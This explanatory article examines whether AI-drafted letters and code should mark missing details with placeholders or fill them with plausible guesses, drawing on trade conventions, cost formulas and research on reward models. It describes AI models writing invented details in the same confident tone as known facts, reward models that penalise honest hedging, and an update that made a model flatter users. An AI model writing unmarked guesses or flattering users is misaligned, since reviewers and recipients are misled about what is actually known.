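# Visible placeholders versus polished guesses in AI-generated drafts

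## What can a draft do when a detail is missing?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini draft letters, reports, contracts and computer programs from material supplied by users, which is often incomplete. For example, a letter may need a date that nobody gave, or a program may need a server address that only its owner has. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, so it can nearly always produce a date or an address in the right format. A silent guess is a plausible detail that the assistant made up or inferred but wrote as if it were known. The assistant can also leave a visible placeholder, or marked gap, to show that something is missing and that somebody must supply it. This is usually a bracket such as [date] in a letter, or a comment that begins with TODO in a program.

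Most drafts go to a reviewer, who checks and completes them before use. Whether the reviewer notices a missing or guessed detail depends largely on how closely they read and whether the draft marks it.

### One sentence, six ways

Suppose a consultant returns from a client meeting and asks an assistant to write the follow-up email. The notes record that the client wants a new website, that work starts on 3 March, and that the two sides agreed a budget, but they omit the amount. The email should state the amount, because the client will treat the email as the written confirmation. The assistant has six ways to proceed.

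| Option | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Silent guess | As agreed, the budget for the website is $40,000. |
| Marked guess | As agreed, the budget for the website is [$40,000? Not in the notes, please check]. |
| Marked gap | As agreed, the budget for the website is [agreed budget]. |
| Vague wording | The budget for the website is as we agreed at the meeting. |
| Unmarked omission | Work on the website will start on 3 March. (The email never mentions the budget.) |
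| Question before drafting | To the consultant: What budget did you agree? The notes don't give the figure. |

The silent guess looks just as the sentence would have if the notes had contained the figure. It may even be right, since $40,000 could be a common price for such work. But nothing in the email shows where the number came from, so the consultant has to notice that this one detail has no source and then put in the true price. If the guess is wrong and the consultant doesn't notice, the client receives written confirmation of the wrong price.

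With a marked guess, the consultant sees the same figure flagged for checking. A consultant who remembers the meeting can quickly confirm or correct it, but one who only half remembers may accept the number because it is already on the page. A marked gap avoids this by naming only the kind of detail that is missing, so the consultant has to recall it or find it. If the consultant forgets to fill the gap, the client receives an email with a bracketed placeholder, which is embarrassing, but no client will mistake it for a price.

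Vague wording is true whatever the figure was, and the email could go out as it stands. That might be enough for a thank-you note, but not for a confirmation. If the two sides remember different sums, neither will find out from this email. Nothing in the wording shows that a figure is missing, so the consultant may never realise that one belonged there. Leaving the detail out entirely, with no marker, is even harder to spot, because every sentence in the email is correct and the consultant has to compare the text with a mental list of what it should have contained.

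Asking a question first keeps a wrong figure out of the draft, but the consultant has no draft until they answer. That delay matters little in a live chat and a good deal if the consultant set the assistant to work and went to lunch. An assistant can also combine the options, for instance by writing the email with a marked gap and putting the question underneath. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be right and what a wrong one would do.

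*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested several of these options on AI-written biographies in which human annotators had labelled each small claim as factual or not. Some participants saw the sentence "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" unchanged, as in a silent guess. Others saw the doubtful part highlighted, which is close to a marked guess, replaced with "[..]", or made vaguer, so that he moved to "another country in the 1950s". Another version highlighted the reliable parts instead. The 148 participants trusted the system more when it removed the doubtful claims or made them vague than when it displayed them, and they did not think the answers were any worse. However, they were reading answers to questions, not completing a draft, and trusting a system is different from catching its errors.

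A small design study that preceded the experiment is more directly relevant to marked gaps. Do and Geyer asked six people how a text should show that something had been removed. Most preferred "[..]" both to removal without a trace and to the long label "[text removed due to uncertainty]", because they wanted little clutter but still wanted to know that text was missing. Six people are too few to settle much, and "[..]" is less informative than [agreed budget] because it doesn't show what the reader should supply.

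### Four kinds of missing detail

In the example, only the user knows the budget. The two sides said the figure aloud and nobody wrote it down, so a more capable model would not know it either.

If the consultant's firm keeps a signed quotation in a shared folder, an assistant with access to that folder should look up the amount missing from the notes before it resorts to any of the six options. The draft can then mark any doubt that remains after the search, as in [$38,500 in the quotation of 12 February; still current?].

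Suppose next that the email must mention the sales tax on the fee. The model's training text contained tax rates for many places and years, so the model may produce the right rate, last year's, or a neighbouring state's. It has only partly learned this fact, and may give different answers if asked several times. The year in which an architect moved to Paris is the same kind of detail, so the results of Do and Geyer apply more to such details than to the unrecorded budget.

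The figure may also not exist yet. Perhaps the meeting ended with two packages under discussion, one at $30,000 and one at $45,000, and the consultant has not decided which to recommend. An assistant that writes $45,000 makes that choice for the consultant rather than misstating a fact, and searching the files won't expose the mistake because they don't contain a right answer. A marked guess works here as a proposal, and it can show both figures.

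An assistant cannot always tell which kind of missing detail it faces. If a set of notes contains the words "budget agreed", the assistant can't know whether a quotation is on file or the note-taker was being optimistic.

### Rules in human trades

People who write on behalf of others had to deal with missing details long before computers, and several trades have settled rules for them. Medical transcriptionists are in the position most like the assistant's, because they type up what a doctor dictated without having seen the patient, and the doctor signs the result. The rule in *The Book of Style for Medical Transcription* (2008), from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity, is to leave a blank rather than guess.

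The rule has an exception for gaps that only one answer fits. If the recording runs "Temperature 98.6, pulse 60, and", then a garble, then "122/77", the transcriptionist types "blood pressure". If the garble covers the patient's discharge medication, the transcriptionist leaves a blank, because many drugs would fit. For facts that can be looked up, the same manual tells transcriptionists to consult the patient's earlier records where possible and otherwise leave a blank. It also tells them to note what an unfamiliar word sounded like, which is a kind of marked guess. The Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity's manual warns that sending the doctor errors a skilled transcriptionist could have corrected delays the record and costs money.

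The manual's fourth edition, *Book of Style & Standards for Clinical Documentation* (Bryan, 2020), accepts a row of underscores, a bracketed blank or ### as the mark. It also asks for a comment explaining why a report needs review, for example because a left amputation in one section becomes a right amputation in another. Some employers also use software to enforce the rule. Houston Methodist's *Full Dictation Transcription Changes* told the hospital's doctors about one such system. It shows inaudible passages as three asterisks, and a doctor cannot sign the note until text has replaced every set. A rule that prevents a draft from being sent, submitted or run while gaps remain is a completion check.

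Journalists and book editors mark a missing detail with "TK", for "to come". Benjamin Dreyer, copy chief of Random House, tells Vershbow in *In Praise of TK* that the author usually inserts it to flag something the book needs before it goes to print. The odd spelling makes the gaps easy to search for, because few English words contain the letters t and k together, whereas a search for TC would turn up many ordinary words. The newsroom glossary from Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, also lists "CQ", which journalists put beside a strange-looking detail to tell the copy desk that it is correct as written. The glossary's example is Donald Trump's "covfefe". A newsroom draft can therefore show which oddities somebody has already checked, while none of the six versions of the budget sentence does.

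In The Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading*, an editor answering a reader's question advises against TK and prefers a description of exactly what is missing. By that standard, [agreed budget] is better than TK, and [agreed budget, see your notes of the meeting] might be better still. The editor adds that any placeholder must stop the project at some point before publication.

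Lawyers can mark a missing detail with square brackets. *Digging Contracts Out of the Hole* (2018) sets out a notation for contract drafts in which a clause on the sale of stock contains "[Number of Shares]" where the figure will go. Other kinds of bracket mark defined terms and cross-references, so that nobody confuses a blank with a definition. Brackets in contracts can also enclose wording that the parties have yet to settle, and these sometimes remain in the final contract. Jackson (2016), in *Contract details*, describes an English case from 2015, *Imperial Chemical Industries v Merit Merrell Technology*, in which the final contract still had brackets around the name of the body that would appoint an adjudicator in a dispute. The judge took the brackets to be deliberate and read them to mean that the bracketed body would act unless the contract named another one elsewhere, which it did.

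Classical scholars publish texts with gaps in them, and they have the most exact system for marking what is missing. Editors of damaged inscriptions follow the Leiden conventions, which scholars agreed on in 1931. In IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online edition of inscriptions from Roman Tripolitania, square brackets enclose text that the stone has lost and the editor has restored. If the editor cannot restore the text, the brackets hold only an estimate of its length, such as "c. 4" for about four characters, or a question mark if the length is unknown. Readers can therefore easily tell an editor's proposed text from a gap.

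EpiDoc, a set of guidelines that puts these conventions into digital form, keeps that distinction in the underlying code. *Editorial restoration* (Tupman and Bodard, 2026) requires the encoder to record why the editor had to supply the text, which may be based on a comparison with other texts or on knowledge of the context. If an editor can restore only part of a damaged stretch, EpiDoc requires separate codes for the restored part and the remaining gap, even though both appear in print inside one pair of brackets. *Editorial restoration* also uses a question mark for uncertain restorations, as in its example "Bon[ifatius?]".

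Even so, these careful marks did not stop scholars from relying on guesses. Badian (1993), in *Alexander and Philippi*, complains of "history from square brackets". The historian N.G.L. Hammond had accepted a restoration of a broken inscription about the city of Philippi under Alexander the Great. The restoration placed the word "king" in a gap before Alexander's name, and Hammond called it almost certain. It suited a theory that official texts of the time already gave Macedonian rulers that title. Badian thought earlier scholars had proposed such restorations because they favoured the theory, and that the restorations were then treated as evidence for it. He did not say that the theory was false, only that there was no evidence for it outside the brackets. His account is one side of a dispute and does not measure how common the problem is, but it shows that readers can come to disregard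 a mark that is still on the page.

### Preference training and calibration

AI drafts already contain visible placeholders, such as the "[INSERT method of speed determination]" in the sample police report that opens Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. A transcriptionist leaves a blank because a manual requires it and a supervisor checks. Users and companies can also give a language model written instructions, but much of its behaviour comes from training.

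Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that raters prefer. A rater, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two answers to the same request. Paying people to judge every answer produced in training is impractical, so developers usually collect a large set of comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard form, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The assistant then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly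 from the comparisons. A rater who compares the email containing $40,000 with the email containing [agreed budget] was not at the meeting and cannot know the true figure, so the choice records which email looked better, and the reward model learns to predict that.

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is, or sounds, and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it gives 80% confidence are true. This differs from accuracy. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance at every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the result. In written drafts, the confidence a model could report may differ from the confidence its wording conveys. A model might put the chance that the budget was exactly $40,000 at one in twenty and still write "the budget is $40,000" in the same tone it uses for the start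 date in the notes. Good calibration is most useful for facts the model half knows, because it lets an assistant use a confidence threshold to decide which details to mark. If a well-calibrated assistant marks every detail below 90% confidence, a reviewer can expect at most about one in ten of the unmarked details to be wrong. For the unrecorded budget, a well-calibrated model would give every possible figure a low probability, which is reason enough to leave a gap or ask. Calibration doesn't apply to a choice that the consultant has not yet made, because no answer is true or false.

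## When is a marked gap better than a guess?

A 90% threshold makes sense only if the reviewer can accept one wrong detail in ten, which depends on the detail. A consultant can send a slightly off closing line in one email out of ten without any problem, but will soon lose clients if one in ten confirms the wrong price. The choice between a gap and a guess therefore depends on the likely consequences of each.

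### A cost comparison

The comparison below is an illustration, and its inputs are assumptions, not measurements. It expresses every cost in minutes, including harms such as an annoyed client that are not really lost time. A marked gap costs

f + uL

where f is the time the reviewer needs to fill it, u is the chance that it stays in the final text as a leftover placeholder, and L is the cost if it does. A silent guess costs

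v + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)H]

where v is the time the reviewer spends checking it and p is the chance that it is right. If it is wrong, the reviewer catches it with probability d and spends r repairing it. Otherwise it gets through and does harm H.

| Input | Budget figure | Closing line |
|---|---|---|
| f, time to fill the gap | 1 | 1 |
| u, chance the gap stays in | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| L, cost if it stays in | 10 | 10 |
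| **Cost of the gap** | **1.2** | **1.2** |
| v, time to check the guess | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| p, chance the guess is right | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| d, chance the reviewer catches a wrong guess | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| r, time to repair it | 1 | 0.2 |
| H, harm if it gets through | 60 | 1 |
| **Cost of the guess** | **21.55** | **0.114** |

In the budget case, the consultant needs a minute to remember the agreed sum or find it in a diary. There is also a 2% chance that the draft reaches the client with the bracket still in it, which would take ten minutes to apologise for and fix. The gap therefore takes an average of 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.2 minutes. The guess of $40,000 has a 30% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the consultant has a 50% chance of missing the error, and a wrong price that reaches the client causes an hour of trouble. The guess therefore takes an average of 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 60) = 21.55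 minutes, of which 21 come from wrong prices the consultant misses.

Suppose the notes also don't say how to end the email. The assistant could write [closing line] or "I look forward to working with you." The loss from the gap is 1.2 minutes, as before. The guess will nearly always be suitable, and it will do little harm if it isn't. The loss from the guess is 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.114 minutes, or about seven seconds.

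Since the inputs are assumptions, it matters how far each would have to move, with the others held still, before the cheaper option changed.

| Input | Budget: the guess becomes cheaper if the input is | Closing line: the gap becomes cheaper if the input is |
|---|---|---|
| p | above 0.967 | no value does it |
| d | above 0.993 | no value does it |
| H | below 1.9 minutes | above 218 minutes |
| r | no value does it | above 24 minutes |
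| v | no value does it | above 1.2 minutes |
| f | above 21 minutes | no value does it |
| L | above 17 hours | no value does it |
| u | no value does it | no value does it |

H is the only input that can reverse both results. A wrong budget is nearly harmless in a note that the consultant will only use to prepare for a call, so the assistant may as well guess it. A closing line can do serious harm if it contains a promise, such as "We guarantee that the site will be live by June."

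For the budget, even a reviewer who caught 99 out of 100 wrong prices would not be quite careful enough to make a silent guess better than a marked gap. It is also hardest to estimate d by reasoning alone, because it depends on how closely people read, which only experiments can measure.

### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's email assistant

Engineers worked out the core of this comparison for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A program that reads handwritten digits, for instance, can pass a smudged one to a clerk instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow (1970) with the cost-based version, in which the program may abstain on uncertain cases to minimize expected loss.

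In the simplest form, an error costs 1, an abstention costs some smaller amount t, and a correct answer costs nothing. The best guess has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the program should abstain whenever 1 − p is greater than t. The formulas for drafts rearrange into the same rule. The assistant should leave a gap whenever

1 − p > (f + uL − v) / (dr + (1 − d)H)

For the budget, the right-hand side is 1/30.5, so a gap is better when the chance of error exceeds 3.3%. For the closing line, it is 3.9, and a probability can't exceed 1, so a gap is never better.

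*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the estimates of p contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each category and reported better results on remote-sensing images. It did not test drafts, but the same problem applies to them. If a model is more overconfident about prices than about job titles, a single threshold will let through too many wrong prices or leave too many gaps for job titles.

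A draft with a gap is still mostly finished, whereas a classifier that abstains produces no answer for that input. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, covers a case closer to drafting, in which software shares the work with its user. His example, LookOut, read a person's email and estimated how likely that person was to want a meeting in the calendar. It used the estimate to compare the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. If the program can also ask the user, the comparison yields two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

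Horvitz also recommended that, under uncertainty, a program do less but do it correctly. If LookOut could not determine when a meeting should take place, it could open the calendar at roughly the right dates and let the user finish. An email that is complete except for the placeholder [agreed budget] follows the same principle. The user gets most of the benefit of the draft and has nothing to undo.

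### Asking before drafting

The consultant needs a minute to supply the budget, whether by answering the assistant's question or by typing it into the email. Asking first adds a wait and avoids only the expected loss from a leftover placeholder, uL, which is 0.2 minutes (12 seconds). The assistant should therefore write the email with a gap unless the wait would cause a smaller loss than that. In a live chat the two options are about equal, but if the consultant is away, the question could go unanswered for an hour.

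A marked gap is less useful when the missing detail affects the rest of the text. Suppose the $30,000 package is a five-page site and the $45,000 package includes an online shop. The timetable and the list of what the client must supply both depend on the choice. An email with a gap for the price but four paragraphs about the shop contains an unmarked guess that the $45,000 package is the right one. If that guess is wrong, the consultant has to rewrite the email, and answering a question at the start would have taken less time.

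Research on clarifying questions has mostly dealt with ambiguous requests rather than blanks in a draft, but it bears on when an assistant should ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, pointed out that a rater who judges only the first reply sees the nuisance of a question but not its benefit, which comes a turn later. They simulated how each conversation would continue and judged the first reply by how the conversation turned out. Models trained on those judgements gave better answers to ambiguous factual questions.

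An assistant can only ask about a missing detail if it recognises that the detail is missing. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on descriptions of software problems with details removed, and let them question a simulated user who had the full version. The agents solved more of the problems when they asked questions, but they were poor at telling which descriptions lacked details. Today's models are much stronger and may notice more. The simulated user also answered at once, which makes asking questions look like less of a burden than it is.

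A model can provide some of the benefit without stopping. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a feature of GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, that shows a plan at the outset so the user can change course while the model is still working. A consultant who saw "email confirming the $45,000 package" in such a plan could object before the model wrote the email, and one who had no objection wouldn't need to reply. This works only if the user is watching while the model works.

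### Which missing details deserve a gap?

The unrecorded budget is the clearest case for a gap. Only the user knows the figure, so p is low, and because the user knows it, f is low too. The exception is a gap that only one answer fits, which medical transcriptionists fill in. In that case p is close to 1, and a blank would only waste the doctor's time.

If a detail is on file, the assistant should search for it, which takes almost none of the user's time. Suppose the assistant finds $38,500 in a signed quotation, and there is a 95% chance that the figure is still current. If the assistant writes it into the email without comment, the expected time is 0.2 + 0.05 × 30.5 = 1.7 minutes, which is still more than for the gap. If the draft instead marks the figure as a guess and gives its source, and the consultant then spends half a minute on it and catches 95% of errors, the expected time falls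 to 0.5 + 0.05 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60) = 0.7 minutes, the shortest so far. A poor guess can still take longer than a gap even when it is marked. The invented $40,000, with its 30% chance of being right, takes about 3.3 minutes with the same careful review, nearly three times as long as the gap.

Facts the model half-knows are harder to handle, because the user may not know them either. If the consultant needs five minutes to look up the sales tax rate, a gap takes 5.2 minutes of their time. If the model's rate has a 90% chance of being right and the other inputs are the same as for the budget, a silent guess takes an average of 3.25 minutes, so guessing is better. The gap becomes better once a wrong rate would cause more than 99 minutes of trouble, which is easy to imagine if the firm copies the rate into its invoices. An assistant with web access should avoid the choice by finding the current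 rate and showing its source. A bare question mark after the rate helps less, since the consultant would have to do the same five-minute search to remove it.

If the consultant has not yet made a choice, p is undefined, and the relevant harm is that the client receives an offer nobody decided to make. A marked guess that shows both prices is enough when the choice affects only one sentence, but the assistant should ask the consultant when it affects the whole email.

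### Drafts that nobody reads before use

Some drafts are used without review. A company might let an assistant answer routine customer emails overnight, or feed its output into another program. Nobody then fills the gap or checks the guess, so f, v and d are all 0 and u is 1. The expected loss is L for a gap and (1 − p)H for a guess.

For the budget, this comes to 10 minutes for the gap and 42 for the guess. A bracket is better for the client than a guessed price as long as the guess has less than an 83% chance of being right. For the closing line, it comes to 10 minutes for the gap and 0.05 minutes for the guess. Vague wording may be better than either option for the budget, though it is a weak choice when a reviewer could have supplied the figure. "The budget is as we agreed at the meeting" is true, and at worst the client writes back to ask for the number.

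Better still, a completion check like Houston Methodist's can hold the email until a person has dealt with the gap. The check only works on marked gaps, so it doesn't detect unmarked guesses or vague wording.

When another program reads the output, the format may leave no room for a marked gap. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how it wants its models to behave, notes that some developers' applications use the output directly and typically require a precise format (OpenAI, 2025). A program might stop at a bracketed placeholder in a date field, which would at least alert somebody, or it might store the placeholder as if it were a date. An empty field with a separate note of what is missing is safer. But if a form's designer requires a date and provides no way to record "unknown", the assistant can only guess or fail.

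The same version of the Spec calls for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example. If an assistant sends an email itself, a reviewer has no chance to catch a wrong guess before it does harm.

### The case against gaps

People ask for a draft to save themselves work, and every gap leaves them some of it to do. The formula already includes that work as f. A guess saves little when only the user has the answer. A correct guess at the budget saves the consultant 48 seconds, because filling the gap takes a minute and checking the guess takes 12 seconds, and this guess is correct only three times in ten. Users can fairly complain about a gap when the assistant could have found the detail, as when a consultant sees [agreed budget] in a draft and knows that the quotation was in the shared folder.

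Developers hear similar complaints about other interruptions. In its notes on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI lists fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" among the improvements, because these can break the flow of a conversation. In its notes on GPT-5.4 Thinking from the same month, it promises "less back and forth". Neither remark is about brackets in drafts, and a caveat that gives the user more to read is different from a gap that shows the user what to type. But a company that treats friction as a defect has a reason to discourage both caveats and gaps.

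A second complaint is that many small gaps can make a draft useless. Filling twenty gaps at a minute each takes longer than writing a short email. The user is also more likely to miss one. If each gap has an independent 2% chance of staying in, the chance that at least one reaches the client is 6% with three gaps and 33% with twenty. The assistant should therefore reserve gaps for details where H is high. In the consultant's email, it should guess the greeting, the closing line and the order of the points, and leave a gap for the price. If nearly all the important details are missing, the user doesn't yet have the material for a draft, and a short list of questions would be more useful than a draft full of gaps.

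Some users also want invented content. A designer who is laying out an invoice needs a customer name and an address of realistic length, and a teacher may want a sample letter of complaint for a class to correct. Nobody will take these details for facts, so H is close to zero, and a bracket would spoil the result. The sample could still cause harm later if somebody copies the invoice and sends it with the fictional bank details in place. The assistant can reduce that risk without leaving gaps by choosing recognisably fake details, such as a North American telephone number between 555-0100 and 555-0199, a range set aside for fiction. It can also label the contents as samples at the top of the page.

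Nobody knows p, d or H for a real email, so the formula's decimals are falsely precise. But rough estimates are enough when one option is far worse than the other. The budget guess came out 18 times as bad as the gap, and the closing-line gap more than ten times as bad as the guess. In close cases a rough estimate may pick the wrong option, but that option will be only slightly worse.

### What developers tell their models to do

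OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how they want their models to behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. OpenAI issued the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version organises its guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. A made-up budget written in the same tone as the recorded start date hides the uncertainty and makes the draft unreliable. The values don't settle whether the draft should contain a bracket, a marked guess or a question, and the update dropped much of the older guidance on style.

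Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the different readings if it can and seek clarification as needed. He also quotes a passage on decisions that users have yet to make. The model may help a user think through a choice, but it should not treat its own prediction of the outcome "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The same principle applies to the choice between the two website packages.

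Another part of the new guidance is in tension with this. The model should draw on past conversations and other context, and Mowshowitz reports that it should do so silently or naturally when possible. Most people would want that for a preferred tone or a client's first name. But suppose the assistant remembers that the consultant's last three websites cost $40,000 each. If it puts that figure into the new email without comment, it is still guessing. The figure is more likely to be right than an invented one, but it looks just as polished. The Spec's requirement to be honest about uncertainty should take precedence here, since the notes from this meeting gave no figure.

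Older versions of the Model Spec had rules that apply more directly to drafting. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists one from February 2025 that told the model to state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. It was a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, which a user can override implicitly. The October 2025 version told the model to be explicit about any instruction it could not fulfil and then attempt the rest, as an email with a marked gap does. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises, according to its release notes. Mowshowitz judged the October 2026 Spec similar in practice to the previous one, which suggests that the general approach has survived the reorganisation.

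Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, in the version of January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. It holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is in the result. Because asking has drawbacks, the document suggests that on long tasks Claude carries out alone, it put a question to a person or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. A draft email with a marked gap and a question underneath would follow that advice, while a silent guess would be neither clear nor, once the email was sent, reversible.

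These documents record what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that it directly shapes Claude's training but that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It also describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI traced the problem partly to changes meant to make better use of user feedback.

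## Do raters and reward models prefer drafts that look finished?

A developer can ask in its written rules for honesty about uncertainty, but preference training strengthens whatever earns high scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models score an answer lower when it expresses doubt. They showed five reward models the same answer in two forms, one opening with "The answer is" and the other with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The second opening is a hedge, which expresses doubt about a statement but leaves the statement in place. Most research on raters' preferences concerns hedges or general style, so it applies to bracketed placeholders only by analogy.

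### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein and colleagues took their questions from four multiple-choice collections, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, academic subjects and a mixture of other tasks. They also defined how a reward model that is competent at a task should rank the possible answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, U the added hedge and r the score, the ideal is

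r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

The plain correct answer ranks first because a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. The plain wrong answer ranks last because nothing warns the reader of the error. In a draft, a plain wrong answer corresponds to a wrong silent guess, and a hedged wrong answer is close to a marked guess. The ranking doesn't cover marked gaps, since all four versions contain an answer.

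All five reward models wrongly ranked unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | How often a hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
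| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |

The ranges in the last column cover the four collections. A good reward model would score above 50% on all of them, but the only result above 50% was the AllenAI model's 62.6% on general knowledge. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, yet on mathematics it chose a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

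DeBERTa, released in 2023, is the oldest of the five. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small loss doesn't show that it handles doubt better. In a separate test on school mathematics, it picked the correct solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The four newer models penalized hedges even when doubt was reasonable. On mathematics questions that they got wrong, they still favored the plain version of the correct answer more than 99% of the time. The exception was again in general knowledge, where the AllenAI model favored the plain version only 23.5% of the time on questions it got wrong, so a reward model can tolerate some hedging where it is uncertain.

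Length may account for part of the penalty. The hedge adds seven words to an answer that may be only four or five, and newer reward models tend to score padded answers lower. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct mathematics solutions from about 171 words to about 477. On the longer versions, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.0% and the AllenAI model's from 81.2% to 56.2%, while DeBERTa's rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. Developers had trained the newer models on data chosen to remove the old preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A longer, more elaborate draft therefore doesn't always score higher. A marked guess with an explanatory note is longer than a silent guess, so it could lose points for both the doubt and the extra words.

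Fein and colleagues also added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it could answer and low confidence on the rest. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's own correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five, and about zero for DeBERTa. If an assistant attached a confidence level to a guessed tax rate, these models' scores would therefore be a poor guide to whether that level was deserved. The preference for directness seems fairly simple, since Fein and colleagues removed most of the accuracy loss with a small adjustment to the models' internal representations.

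### What human raters preferred

Reward models learn from comparisons, so their bias against hedges may come from human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, examined four datasets used to train DeBERTa. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Emphatic wording such as "I'm certain" was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters' bias against doubt did not extend to a preference for certainty. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, likewise treats confidence and hedging as separate attributes. An unmarked guess fits these preferences well because it is usually a plain statement, without hedges or emphasis.

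The dataset counts do not control for whether the texts were correct. Models may hedge more when they know less, so raters could be rejecting hedged texts for their errors. Another part of the same study supports this explanation. When the researchers prompted models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Some of the apparent bias against doubt may therefore be a reasonable preference for better answers. Fein and colleagues' reward-model test is stronger on this point because it held the answer fixed.

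Zhou and colleagues also ran DeBERTa on openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the standard formula for reward scores, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons, a far stronger preference than the raters showed. These scores probably exaggerate the model's preference, because a bare opening is a strange thing to score. When Fein and colleagues gave the same reward model complete correct answers, it preferred the plain version between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the collection and on whether the model had got the question right.

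A related experiment suggests that people treat a statement without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the start of an AI's answers to 106 questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. The experiment measured trust rather than preference, but a rater may well read "the budget for the website is $40,000" as a confident statement too.

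Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tasks closer to drafting. Their models summarised news articles and wrote how-to guides, as well as product descriptions based on a title and a specification. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to vary their tone, for example to write assertively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Crowdworkers evaluated 1,500 outputs, with separate groups rating overall quality, marking errors and rating assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers missed.

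The crowdworkers missed both factual errors and places where a text misrepresented the material it was given, more often in assertive texts and less often in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. A product description that misstates its specification resembles a draft that contradicts the user's notes, so this result applies more directly to silent guesses than a result from trivia questions would. However, the experiment tested the effect of tone and did not compare texts that differed only in one invented detail.

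Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). That doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because they may perceive good writing as assertive.

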